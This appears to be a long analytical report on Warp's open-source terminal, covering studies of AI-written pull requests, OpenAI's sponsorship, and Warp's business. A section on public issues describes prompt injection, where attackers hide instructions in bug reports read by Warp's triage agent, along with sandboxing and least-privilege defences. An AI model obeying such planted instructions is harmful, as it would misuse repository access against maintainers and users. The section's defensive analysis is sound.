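Agents are good at making tests pass, and Warp asks contributors for a lot of tests. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined whether maintainers would accept AI-written code that passes tests. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that gives an agent real problems from open-source projects and grades the solution by running tests. METR asked four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written pull requests as if deciding whether to merge them.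 The maintainers work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed. Their merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score, according to a daily.dev summary of the same title. Because maintainers sometimes reject sound code, the researchers also had them judge human-written pull requests and adjusted for the result. The reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code, and failure to do the main thing the issue asked for.

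The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025, and newer ones are much better. METR also gave them only one attempt, with no chance to respond to feedback, so it didn't claim to have found a basic limit on what agents can do. Contributors to Warp get several rounds of feedback from both Oz and an engineer. METR's result therefore can't predict Warp's merge rate, but it supports Warp's decision to have a person try each change and read the code even when every test has passed.

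### What review costs, and who does it

If reviewers have to go over agents' code more often, that offsets some of the work agents save by writing it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Zhong et al., 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that humans went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. That is a modest amount of extra work per pull request, but it would matter more at a project where agents also multiply the number of pull requests.

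However, in the data behind *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 50.2% of agent pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human ones, and the agent pull requests spent less time in review. Both results can hold, because reviewers may approve or ignore a lot of agent code without comment and still need extra rounds for the part they do discuss. *3100 Opinions* also reasonably argues that if the agent counts as the author, the person who started it is already an independent reviewer. This is true only if that person can judge the code, and Warp invites people who can't to take part.

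Other agents now do much of the reviewing too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agent and human pull requests within the same repositories. Among agent pull requests with any recorded review, 57.63% were reviewed only by other agents, 34.29% by both agents and people, and 8.08% by people alone. Agent-only review was nearly as common for human pull requests, at 52.93%. About a quarter of people's comments on agent pull requests were commands to steer an agent, which is supervision rather than review.

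Warp is strict by this standard, since an employee reviews every outside change after Oz does. It is less certain that Warp will stay strict. In his August description of Warp Factories, Lloyd gives the example of a server crash fix that could be merged directly after an agent's review, if the customer's policies allow it.

### What happens after the merge

Code that passes review can still cause problems later. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed pull requests by five agents and by humans for 90 days after they were merged. Projects undid (reverted) 11.5% of the human changes and 10.5% of Claude Code's. The study found no clear difference between the two, because it included only 267 Claude Code pull requests and their odds of being reverted could plausibly be anywhere from 40% lower to 36% higher than for humans.

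The same study looked for "security smells", code patterns that often accompany a security weakness. Agents as a group did slightly better than people, with at least one smell in 2.9% of their pull requests. But the rate varied by agent. It was 1.6% for Cursor, 2.5% for Codex, and 9.5% for Claude Code, which is roughly twice the human rate.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 repositories and reached a less favourable result. Agent-written code didn't need more maintenance overall than human code, but a larger share of its maintenance was to correct faults, and it introduced more security weaknesses and more vulnerable dependencies. The two studies may disagree about security partly because they used different measures and samples. Projects that merged more code without review had a heavier maintenance burden from their agents' code,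 which seems to be the most relevant finding for Warp. This is only a correlation, since a carelessly run project might skip review and also have other problems, but it still gives Warp a reason to be careful about removing its human reviewers.

A merge is also weak evidence of code quality, so even a complete count of Warp's merged pull requests wouldn't establish how good they were. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in Python projects, using SonarQube, a code-checking tool, to compare the code before and after each fix. The fixes had introduced new problems, mostly poor design. Bugs were less common but often severe. Nearly all of the apparent difference between agents disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how much code each had changed. The study didn't compare agents with people, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

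### Public issues as untrusted text

Anyone with a GitHub account can write text that Warp's agents will read. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text and can confuse the two, so an attacker might hide instructions in a bug report, a technique known as prompt injection. On 11 May 2026 the security company Snyk audited the instructions for Warp's triage agent and rated them a medium risk for prompt injection because they direct the agent to treat public issues, comments and attachments as its main evidence. The audit didn't report that anyone had exploited this weakness.

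Agents have to read issues to do their work, so the protection has to come from limiting what a misled agent could do. Warp says that Oz runs agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments built with Docker, and keeps an audit trail of every run. In May Lloyd told Software Engineering Daily that agents should also have as few privileges, secrets and files as possible, and limited network access. Oz stores each conversation and tool use, so that after an attack people can trace what the agent did. However, Lloyd was describing what companies should want from Oz and didn't go through the settings on Warp's own repository.

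The contribution process adds some protection. The triage agent writes its findings to a file and an ordinary program updates GitHub, so a misled agent can do less than it could with direct control. A person also reviews outside code before the merge and any edit that the self-improvement loop proposes to the agents' instructions. An agent that writes code needs wider access than one that sorts issues, so Warp's exposure will grow if it gives agents more of the implementation work. Audit trails help people find and repair damage but don't prevent it.

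### Measurements that would settle it

Warp could answer most of this from its own records. For each pull request, it would have to record whether Oz wrote the code, a contributor wrote it with another agent, or someone wrote it by hand. Contributors would have to say honestly which of the last two applied, as some other projects already require. Warp could then take every pull request opened in a given month, wait until nearly all had closed, and publish the share merged for each kind of author.

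Quality would take longer to measure. Useful measures are how many merged changes Warp reverts within 90 days and how many need a later bug fix, again by kind of author. Since agents may get the easier work, the comparison should be between changes of similar size in the same part of the program. Warp would also have to track how long its engineers spend on specs, review and finishing touches for each merged change. Otherwise, a high merge rate might only mean that employees are repairing a lot of agents' code.

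Warp has built some of the tools for this. The scorers in Warp Factories are supposed to assess how good a change was and whether it caused defects. A dashboard pictured in the August announcement shows a cost of $57.55 per pull request and 93% "code quality" for April to July. Lloyd doesn't say whether those are Warp's own results or how the 93% was calculated. An agent's score of another agent's code would in any case be weaker evidence than a revert, which shows that somebody had to undo the change.

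Even good records would not solve the problem that people choose which tasks to give to agents. Warp could avoid this by assigning ready issues at random, half to Oz and half to engineers working however they like. If the trial used the 1,300 issues Lloyd counted in June and all of them led to merged changes, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the revert rate from 11.5%, the human rate in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, to 17%. But Warp's engineers would have to handle 650 issues that the company had hoped to leave to agents. A trial with 130 issues would be much easier to run but could detect only a very large difference.

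## What OpenAI gives and what it gets

OpenAI pays for at least some of the tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) that Oz uses to triage issues and review pull requests. In Warp's launch-day essay on the virtuous loop, Lloyd thanked OpenAI "for sponsoring Oz usage at Warp". Press coverage described the support as token credits for the agents that manage the repository.

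### What the sponsorship covers

Warp called OpenAI the "founding sponsor" in its announcement and the "flagship sponsor" in a press release the same day. It defined neither title, and neither document gives an amount, a duration or any conditions, nor does the customer story about Warp that OpenAI published on 27 May. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI covers all of Oz's work on the repository or a small part of it, or what Warp promised in return.

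An Oz run uses a model and a cloud computer on which the agent works, and both cost money. Credits for OpenAI's models would cover only the model. Lloyd's phrase "Oz usage" could include both, if OpenAI pays Warp in cash. It's also unclear whether OpenAI helps pay for the Oz credits that Warp offers to other open-source projects.

The sum needn't be large. Warp's August dashboard shows a cost of $57.55 per pull request. At that price, agents could have implemented all 1,300 issues in Lloyd's June backlog for about $75,000. The dashboard figure may come from sample data, and the estimate leaves out triage and the review of outsiders' code, so the real cost could be several times higher. Segner reports that Warp has raised $73 million, so it could probably have paid even the higher amount without a sponsor. Warp may have valued OpenAI's name as much as the tokens.

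Credits presumably also cost OpenAI less than their face value, because it is giving away the output of its own models. Warp can spend them only with OpenAI, which gives it a reason to keep the repository's agents on GPT models even if another company's models do better in Warp's tests.

### OpenAI's standard offers to open-source projects

OpenAI does publish amounts and terms for its ordinary support of open-source software. Its $1 million *Codex open source fund* grants projects up to $25,000 each in API credits, which pay for calls to OpenAI's models from other software. The fund could cover 40 grants of the maximum size.

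Individual maintainers can also apply to OpenAI's *Codex for Open Source* for six months of ChatGPT Pro, which includes Codex, and in some cases for access to Codex Security if their repositories need closer security checks. Willison (2026), in *Codex for Open Source*, dates the offer to 7 March and gives the subscription price as $200 a month, which makes six months worth $1,200. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had announced six months of Claude Max for maintainers, at the same monthly price. The two companies were therefore already competing for maintainers when OpenAI agreed to sponsor Warp.

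The *Codex for Open Source Program Terms* let OpenAI revoke any benefit for any reason and change or end the programme at any time. Recipients can't sell or share what they receive, and they must accept that OpenAI may build or fund something similar to their own work. But OpenAI tells developers to use whichever coding tools they prefer, and its examples include OpenCode and Cline, which compete with Codex.

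Warp may have received a grant on similar terms or negotiated its own contract. If OpenAI can withdraw as easily as it can from the standard programme, contributors who rely on free Oz runs are the most exposed, because Warp would then have to pay for those runs itself or offer fewer.

### What OpenAI gets in return

Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead at OpenAI, explained the sponsorship in Warp's announcement, saying OpenAI was excited to support "experiments that explore how AI can help maintainers and contributors" work together at scale. This fits the company's other programmes. It is also good business, because a project that has an agent review every pull request uses more tokens with each new contribution.

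OpenAI's most visible return is publicity. Visitors to the repository see a notice about OpenAI's sponsorship and its GPT models above the description of Warp. A copy of Warp's README saved in August still had that notice. Warp also told contributors that it would prefer them to use Oz, and those who do will probably use OpenAI's models.

OpenAI also got a customer story for the then-new GPT-5.5, which reports that the model used 30% fewer tokens per coding task than GPT-5.4 in Warp's internal benchmarks. That would make each task cheaper unless the price per token had risen by more than 43%. But OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were run or how often each model succeeded, which matters because a model can also use fewer tokens by giving up early. Warp uses OpenAI models as judges in some of its evaluations. If one of them judged this benchmark, it may have scored OpenAI's models too generously.

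The repository is also a public trial. GPT-5.5 has to deal with strangers' bug reports in a program of more than a million lines, and Warp publishes links to the agents' sessions. For a company that sells models for long tasks, such a trial is more persuasive than a private benchmark, though a bad result would be more embarrassing. So far, OpenAI has advertised the benchmark instead. Apart from the 90% figure for Warp's internal pull requests, OpenAI's story gives no results from real development work, and no merge rate, defect rate or cost for the open repository.

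### A sponsor with a rival product

Codex competes with Warp's built-in agent, and OpenAI also uses Codex for much of the work Warp wants to sell through Oz. *Using skills to accelerate OSS maintenance* (Sera, 2026) describes how OpenAI maintains the Python and TypeScript versions of its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Skill files contain the procedures for testing, checking a release and preparing a pull request. Another file specifies when Codex must use them, and GitHub Actions can run the same procedures automatically.

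The two repositories merged 457 pull requests between December 2025 and February 2026, up 45% from 316 in the previous three months. Sera says the new arrangement helped, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. OpenAI now considers it safe to rely on Codex as the required reviewer for straightforward bugs and missing tests. People still review changes that involve choosing between several reasonable designs.

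Sera calls the setup "fairly simple", and it doesn't need Oz. He ends his introduction by inviting other maintainers to apply for OpenAI's free offer. OpenAI is therefore paying for a demonstration of Oz while recruiting some of the same maintainers to Codex.

Lloyd had already acknowledged the risk of being both customer and competitor to another supplier, Anthropic, according to TBPN Digest's *Warp CEO Zach Lloyd introduces Warp 2.0* (2025), a summary of an interview. His answer then was to keep several suppliers, because competition between them improves quality and holds down costs.

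The other possible conflict is personal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is among the backers Warp lists in its press release, so he stands to gain if OpenAI's sponsorship makes Warp more valuable. Warp doesn't give the size of his stake, and there is no public sign that he took part in the decision to sponsor Warp. The connection is easy to miss because Warp mentions it only in the standard company description at the end of the release. OpenAI leaves it out of the customer story, though readers had good reason to want to know about it.

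Like Altman, GV is a Warp backer with ties to a model company. It is the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, and Google sells models and a coding agent that compete with OpenAI's. GV's *From Terminal to Agent* dates the investment to April 2020.

### Whether Warp favours its sponsor

OpenAI's sponsorship probably hasn't bought Warp's loyalty. Warp has mostly made it easier to use competing products, rather than steering users towards Codex or making other agents harder to run. On launch day it added more open-weight models from OpenAI's competitors. Three weeks later, on 19 May, Warp (2026) announced that Oz could run Claude Code, Codex and Warp's own agent side by side.

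In one example on Warp's *Harnesses* documentation page, a Warp agent divides up a task and sends the steps that need careful review to Claude Code and other steps to Codex. There is a technical reason for mixing them. *The Agent Behind the Curtain* (Abdalla, 2026) describes having one agent plan a change, a second write it and a third check it. Giving these roles to different models makes the check more adversarial, since the checker is less likely to share the writer's blind spots.

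Warp also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Segner reports that people had run 10 million Claude Code sessions inside Warp by August 2026 and were adding more than 400,000 a week. If Warp pushed those users away to please OpenAI, it would lose a large part of its audience.

None of this rules out smaller favours. In July 2025 Lloyd told GV that Warp used Claude Sonnet and Opus by default because they were the best at coding in its own evaluations. Nine months later, Warp launched its repository on GPT models. According to OpenAI's customer story, those models performed strongly in Warp's evaluations, and Warp may well have chosen them on merit. But Warp hasn't published the results, so outsiders can't tell how much the choice was due to better models and how much to free tokens.

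### Which models manage the repository

Anthropic held a webinar with Lloyd on 13 May, 15 days after the launch that OpenAI had sponsored. In August it published a customer story that presents the agents managing the same repository as an example of building on Claude. Neither supplier mentions the other in its story. Together with Warp's own statements, they leave a confusing record:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Evidence about the models |
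|---|---|---|
| 28 April | Announcement by Warp | GPT models power the repository's new workflows |
| 13 May | Webinar behind the article by Segner | Lloyd runs the agent that improves triage on Claude Opus 4.7, in a practice repository |
| 27 May | Customer story by OpenAI | Warp uses GPT-5.5 for agents that help manage contributions |
| August | Copy of the README by Warp | GPT models power the workflows |
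| 26 August | Article by Segner | The repository's spec, review and triage agents illustrate how Warp builds on Claude |

OpenAI's claim is the more specific one. Segner writes that Warp builds on Anthropic's platform and uses the self-improvement loop across the whole repository, but doesn't say that Claude runs the repository's agents. Warp may use GPT models to triage and review, and Claude to revise the agents' instructions. Or Lloyd may have chosen Claude for the demonstration because Anthropic was the host.

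The published workflow code doesn't settle the matter. In the May version of Warp's *oz-for-oss*, an optional setting, `WARP_AGENT_MODEL`, replaced Oz's default model, and the documentation didn't name any model. The setting applied to the workflows that ran as GitHub Actions, including those that wrote specs, implemented changes and improved the agents' instructions. Triage and pull request review ran through a separate service, and their list of settings had no equivalent.

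GPT models were therefore probably still doing at least part of the work in August. There's no comparable evidence for December. Warp could clear this up by showing the model's name on each public run. Warp can easily change suppliers for some of the agents, because it only has to change one value in the repository's settings.

### OpenAI's break with Cursor

On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, the coding tool SpaceX had acquired. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, the proposed shutoff date was 12 November, which gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed. Until then Cursor could keep the models it had but would get no new ones.

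OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service. It alleged that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it. It also cited Musk's admission under oath that his AI company xAI, also now part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI used a clause in Cursor's contract that gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control.

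This is OpenAI's side of a dispute with a competitor, and OpenAI also had commercial reasons to weaken Cursor. But it had supplied Cursor for nearly four years and kept doing so after Codex became a rival product, so it apparently ended the relationship because of the new owner, not because of competition alone.

Warp is in a similar position to Cursor before the sale. It sells a coding tool to developers who expect to find OpenAI's models in it, while OpenAI sells those developers an alternative. Offering other companies' models protects Warp only partly. Cursor offered them too, and OpenAI still acknowledged that its decision would hurt the developers who relied on its models there. Warp has also tied itself more closely to OpenAI since the launch. Since September, users have been able to run Warp's agent on their ChatGPT subscriptions, which works only as long as OpenAI permits it.

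The main difference is that Warp remains independent and has OpenAI's chief executive as a backer, so OpenAI has no obvious reason to cut it off. That could change if Warp were for sale. Warp's contract with OpenAI isn't public, but if it has a clause like Cursor's, a buyer that OpenAI distrusts would risk losing the models along with the sponsorship. Some buyers might then offer less for Warp or stay away.

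Many of Warp's users would also be better protected than Cursor's because they run Claude Code or Codex in the terminal, and those programs would keep working if OpenAI stopped supplying Warp. Users of Warp's built-in agent would have to switch to another model.

Losing the sponsorship would hurt the repository less than losing the models. Warp would have to pay for the tokens or move the agents to another supplier. Anthropic is the obvious alternative, but like OpenAI, it competes with Warp. Open-weight models would avoid that conflict, because any hosting company can run them and their developers can't withdraw copies that others already have. Warp would still have to retest its agents' skills on the new model, because it has been revising those skills in response to the old models' mistakes.

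## Whether an open client helps Warp's business

Someone who uses Warp as a plain terminal pays nothing, and anyone may copy the client. Warp makes its money by running agents for people. The open client therefore helps the business only if it brings customers to those agents, or makes the agents better or easier to sell.

### What Warp charges for

Warp has two price lists. The first covers the terminal and its built-in agent. Warp's *Plans & support* lists Build, Max, Business and Enterprise plans, each with an allowance of agent use. In a price snapshot of 13 November, Amplifying (2026) gives the allowance as $20 a month on Build and $200 on Max, which customers spend at the model's API rate. Each of these allowances equals the plan's price, so a customer who uses all of it gets the full fee back in model use. Warp's profit therefore has to come from discounts with its model suppliers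 or from unused allowances.

The second list covers Warp Factories, the platform for automated development. In November Warp offered these plans:

| Plan | Monthly fee per team | Usage included | Fee per agent hour | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | $0 | $3.50 | Up to 10 |
| Scale | $250 | $150 | $3.00 | Up to 50 |
| Enterprise | Negotiated | Negotiated | Volume price | Negotiated |

Start and Scale customers pay for models at API rates, unless a Scale customer brings its own keys. Warp also passes on the cost of the cloud computers, so most of the profit probably comes from the hourly fee. At 200 agent hours a month, either plan costs $700 a month, or $8,400 a year, before models and computing. A few teams like that are worth more to Warp than a large number of people who only want a terminal.

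The New Stack's *Warp's gamble* (2026) points out that Warp had a product before it had an open-source project, whereas companies more often start with the project and build a product on it.

### Two readings of the release

The favourable view is that the open client brings in customers. Developers try it because it's free and open, some start paying for the agent, and their employers later buy the platform. The public repository also lets potential customers watch Warp's agents work on a large program before paying for them. Lloyd gave similar reasoning at launch.

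The unfavourable reading is that Warp had decided terminals were no longer a good business, and that opening the client let it hand much of the upkeep to volunteers and move its engineers to something more profitable.

Both readings can be partly true. Warp could use the repository as a showcase while spending less on the terminal each month, as long as the terminal stayed good enough to show.

### From the terminal to the factory

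Lloyd's June memo is the best evidence that Warp's priorities changed. He told his staff that "our company is now in the factory business", and that this was the only software productivity business that would matter. He wanted engineers to stop thinking of themselves as people who change the product directly. He called the number of features an engineer ships a "failure metric", and preferred to measure the share of changes that agents complete alone and what each one costs. But he reminded engineers that they were still responsible for improving the terminal until the factory was finished.

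A few weeks later, Latent Space asked Lloyd what would happen to the terminal. He called it both a test bed for the factory and a product that almost a million developers used, many as their main working environment. He said Warp still had engineers assigned to improve it. He also expected interactive tools to become less important, and said he wasn't afraid to redirect the product.

Lloyd had an obvious reason to reassure the terminal's users, and he didn't say how many engineers he meant. His prediction about interactive tools is more believable, because it can't have helped him sell a terminal. The test-bed idea gives Warp a reason to keep the program healthy, since a declining product would be a poor demonstration of the factory that maintains it, but it doesn't require Warp to build much that terminal users want.

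On 4 August Warp released its agent as a separate command-line program. According to *Introducing the Warp Agent CLI* (Lloyd, 2026), it runs in Ghostty, iTerm 2, VS Code and the terminals built into Windows and macOS. People can now become customers of the agent without using Warp's terminal, so the terminal matters less as a way to attract them. However, the new program uses Warp's terminal technology, which sits between the agent and the shell. This lets the agent operate full-screen programs such as a database console, or work on a remote machine without installing anything there. Work on the terminal's core can therefore still earn Warp money from people who prefer a competitor's terminal.

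Warp Factories followed on 18 August as a closed beta, and Warp gave qualifying companies $10,000 of initial usage. Work can arrive from Slack, Jira or GitHub, and a coordinating agent, the "foreman", passes it to other agents for triage, planning, coding and review. Lloyd described the platform as decoupled from Warp's other products. The terminal has a built-in connection to it, but Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can connect too, so customers don't need the terminal to use it.

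The Oz name also began to disappear. In August Warp renamed the Oz agent "Warp Agent" throughout the client, and by October it had a documentation page on moving from Oz. In early August the website's product menu listed the terminal first and Oz last. By September Factories was at the top of the menu on a page about benchmarks for testing coding agents on a customer's own code. By November companies could sign up for Factories without applying for the beta.

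Warp's autumn articles were mostly for potential buyers of software factories. One from 29 October and another from 4 November explain how to build a factory, and a third, from 5 November, is about code review. *Overcoming challenges in software factory adoption* (Lloyd, 2026), published on 16 November, advises engineering leaders to move agents from individual laptops to shared infrastructure. Lloyd admits that this takes some freedom away from developers, and that senior engineers with carefully tuned setups may object.

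Individual developers choose terminals, often because they like to arrange their own tools. Lloyd told Latent Space that the factory idea appeals most to whoever runs the engineering team, and that individual engineers may find it mechanical. Having many fans of the terminal inside a company might help Warp get a meeting with that person, but some of them may also resist the purchase, which weakens the favourable reading.

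The terminal may matter little to some of Warp's sales. Warp's *The most flexible way to build your software factory* features Rectangle Health, a customer that used Warp to build an agent called Rex. Rex works in Slack and connects to Jira, so people can give it work without opening a terminal. It writes 35,000 lines of code a week, though that figure doesn't measure the code's value.

### Signs of investment and neglect

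Warp has kept releasing the client roughly every week, and the longest gap between June and early December was 12 days. The frequency is a little misleading because some releases repeat earlier ones. For instance, the notes for 3 and 5 November list the same three bug fixes.

The contents of Warp's releases have changed more than their schedule. Warp listed 51 changes on 24 June and six on 12 November. On 23 July, about two-thirds of the listed improvements were for the text-based agent that became the Agent CLI. By a rough count, seven of the 12 changes on 30 September concerned ordinary terminal features, such as tabs and command history. None of the six on 12 November did. Two of the 16 changes in the 3 December notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *Warp Release Notes* (2026), would matter to someone who never uses an agent. One fixed access to protected folders on a Mac after an update.

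These counts are crude, since one entry can represent an afternoon's work or a month's. Warp also made useful improvements to the terminal in the autumn. In September it added the shell's own completions alongside Warp's, and on 7 October it fixed a crash when users scrolled through their command history.

The numbers GitHub assigns to new issues, pull requests and discussions point the same way, because they have risen more and more slowly since the release:

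| Date in 2026 | Highest number cited | New items a day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 April (Dagdu's issue) | #9545 | |
| 24 June | #13052 | About 60 |
| 27 August | #15569 | About 40 |
| 22 October | #16622 | About 20 |
| 3 December | #17039 | About 10 |

The rates are approximate because the release notes cite only some of the numbers, and cite them late. The rates also combine outsiders' bug reports with the staff's pull requests. Some decline was likely once the publicity faded and people had reported the obvious faults. But a drop to a sixth of the early rate is large, and probably means both outsiders and staff are less active in the repository than in the spring.

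The release notes give little sign that volunteers are doing a growing share of the work on the terminal, as they should be if Warp were successfully handing it over to them. Warp credited contributors by name for 11 changes in its 23 July release, but for no more than two in any release from 2 September to 12 November. Warp doesn't apply these credits consistently, and in June it also gave them to Lloyd. Even so, the terminal seems to be getting less attention from everyone, which is worse for its users than a handover would be.

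Warp's dashboard doesn't identify the company's employees, so it can't show how much of the remaining work they do. Warp still sells plans for the terminal's agent, and that income gives it a reason to keep the program working.

### Revenue and users

OpenAI reported in a customer story on 27 May that Warp's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, "grew 35x last year". Warp opened the client on 28 April 2026. If "last year" means 2025, all of that growth came before the release. If it means the 12 months before the story, only the last month of that period came after the release.

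The same story reports that revenue from large companies had risen more than 500% since the last quarter of 2025, to more than six times its earlier level. Almost all of that period was also before the release. Neither figure comes with a starting amount, and 35-fold growth could mean, for example, going from $100,000 to $3.5 million or from $1 million to $35 million.

Segner reports $73 million in funding, which reflects investors' confidence over several years. The figure doesn't show whether the business is profitable or whether the release helped it.

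The user counts are no more helpful. In an article about the release, *Warp Rethinks Agentic Open Source Development* gives more than 700,000 active users, while Warp's own announcement claimed nearly one million developers. The later figures are similar:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April | Warp's announcement | Nearly 1 million developers |
| Around the release | *Warp Rethinks Agentic Open Source Development* | More than 700,000 active users |
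| 27 May | OpenAI | Nearly 1 million developers |
| 18 August | Warp | Nearly 1 million developers |
| 26 August | Segner | 800,000 monthly developers, and nearly 1 million developers |

Segner gives both numbers in one article, so they presumably count different things. The 800,000 are monthly users. The million may include people who use Warp less often, or everyone with an account. The difference between 700,000 and 800,000 does not establish growth since April, because "active" may not mean monthly.

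The larger figure was "nearly one million" in both April and August. If the release had brought in very many new users, Warp would probably have passed one million and announced it. The phrase could cover an increase of perhaps a tenth, but not a doubling.

### Oz for OSS and the competition

Warp offers to set up the same workflows for other projects through Oz for OSS, which it describes in its README as a partner programme for selected projects. Its staff work directly with the maintainers. Warp promises free credits in its application form and lists a project's community size, active usage, maintenance burden and impact among the factors it considers. Lloyd told maintainers in May that the same workflows suit private repositories and large teams, so a successful partner would be a good advertisement for the paid product.

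On launch day, Warp said it was already working with other open-source repositories, but it didn't name them. No outside project seems to have announced since then that it uses the programme. Some may use it without saying so, but a company would normally publicise a well-known partner to show that its product works, so adoption has probably been small.

CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, names ant-design, Terragrunt, Rocket.Chat and NativeScript among its open-source users and reports reviewing 490,235 open-source pull requests in 30 days. It advertises a two-click installation, and adopting it takes less commitment than joining a programme that reorganises how a project handles its issues. Warp also has to compete for maintainers with OpenAI's free Codex offer.

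Opening the client did little, if anything, to set Warp apart. OpenAI had already published the source code of its Codex command-line program in April 2025, and Google did the same with Gemini CLI two months later. Both used the Apache licence, which is more permissive than the AGPL. Those companies can give away their programs for much the same reason Warp can, because they charge for the models the programs use. Warp's open-source client still includes more than a command-line agent, since it is a whole graphical terminal.

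The hardest competitor for Warp's paid products may be its customers' own engineers. *Trying the Software factory pattern (2026)* describes how the company Imprint put every engineer on Claude Code in January and built its own system for running agents, "Agent Fleet", in July. By September the author was working out how to turn this into a software factory. Imprint wanted something close to what Warp sells and had already built part of it. Lloyd says most organisations he talks to have at least a few engineers doing the same. He argues that building a reliable system takes far more work than the first version suggests. That may be true, but he has to persuade people who already have a first version running.

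### Evidence that would separate the readings

Warp could use its sales records to test whether the open client helps its business. It knows which paying teams had members using the terminal before they bought anything, and when those members first installed it. If many of the teams that bought Factories this autumn began with someone who installed Warp after 28 April, the open client probably helped. Warp would have to compare that share with the share among earlier customers, because its sales were already growing quickly. It could also ask new customers whether they looked at the public repository before signing.

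The Agent CLI allows another comparison, because some people now use Warp's agent in Warp's own terminal and others use it in Ghostty or iTerm 2. If both groups later buy Factories at the same rate, the terminal adds little beyond what the agent does alone. People who choose Warp's terminal may already like the company more, so a modest difference between the groups wouldn't prove much.

Fully testing the unfavourable reading would require Warp to publish how many engineers work on the terminal and how that number has changed since April. Outsiders can check part of it by tracking how long bugs in basic features such as text input, tabs and shell support stay open, and whether employees or volunteers fix them. If bugs stayed open longer and employees fixed fewer of them, that would be strong evidence of neglect, especially if Factories kept improving at the same time.
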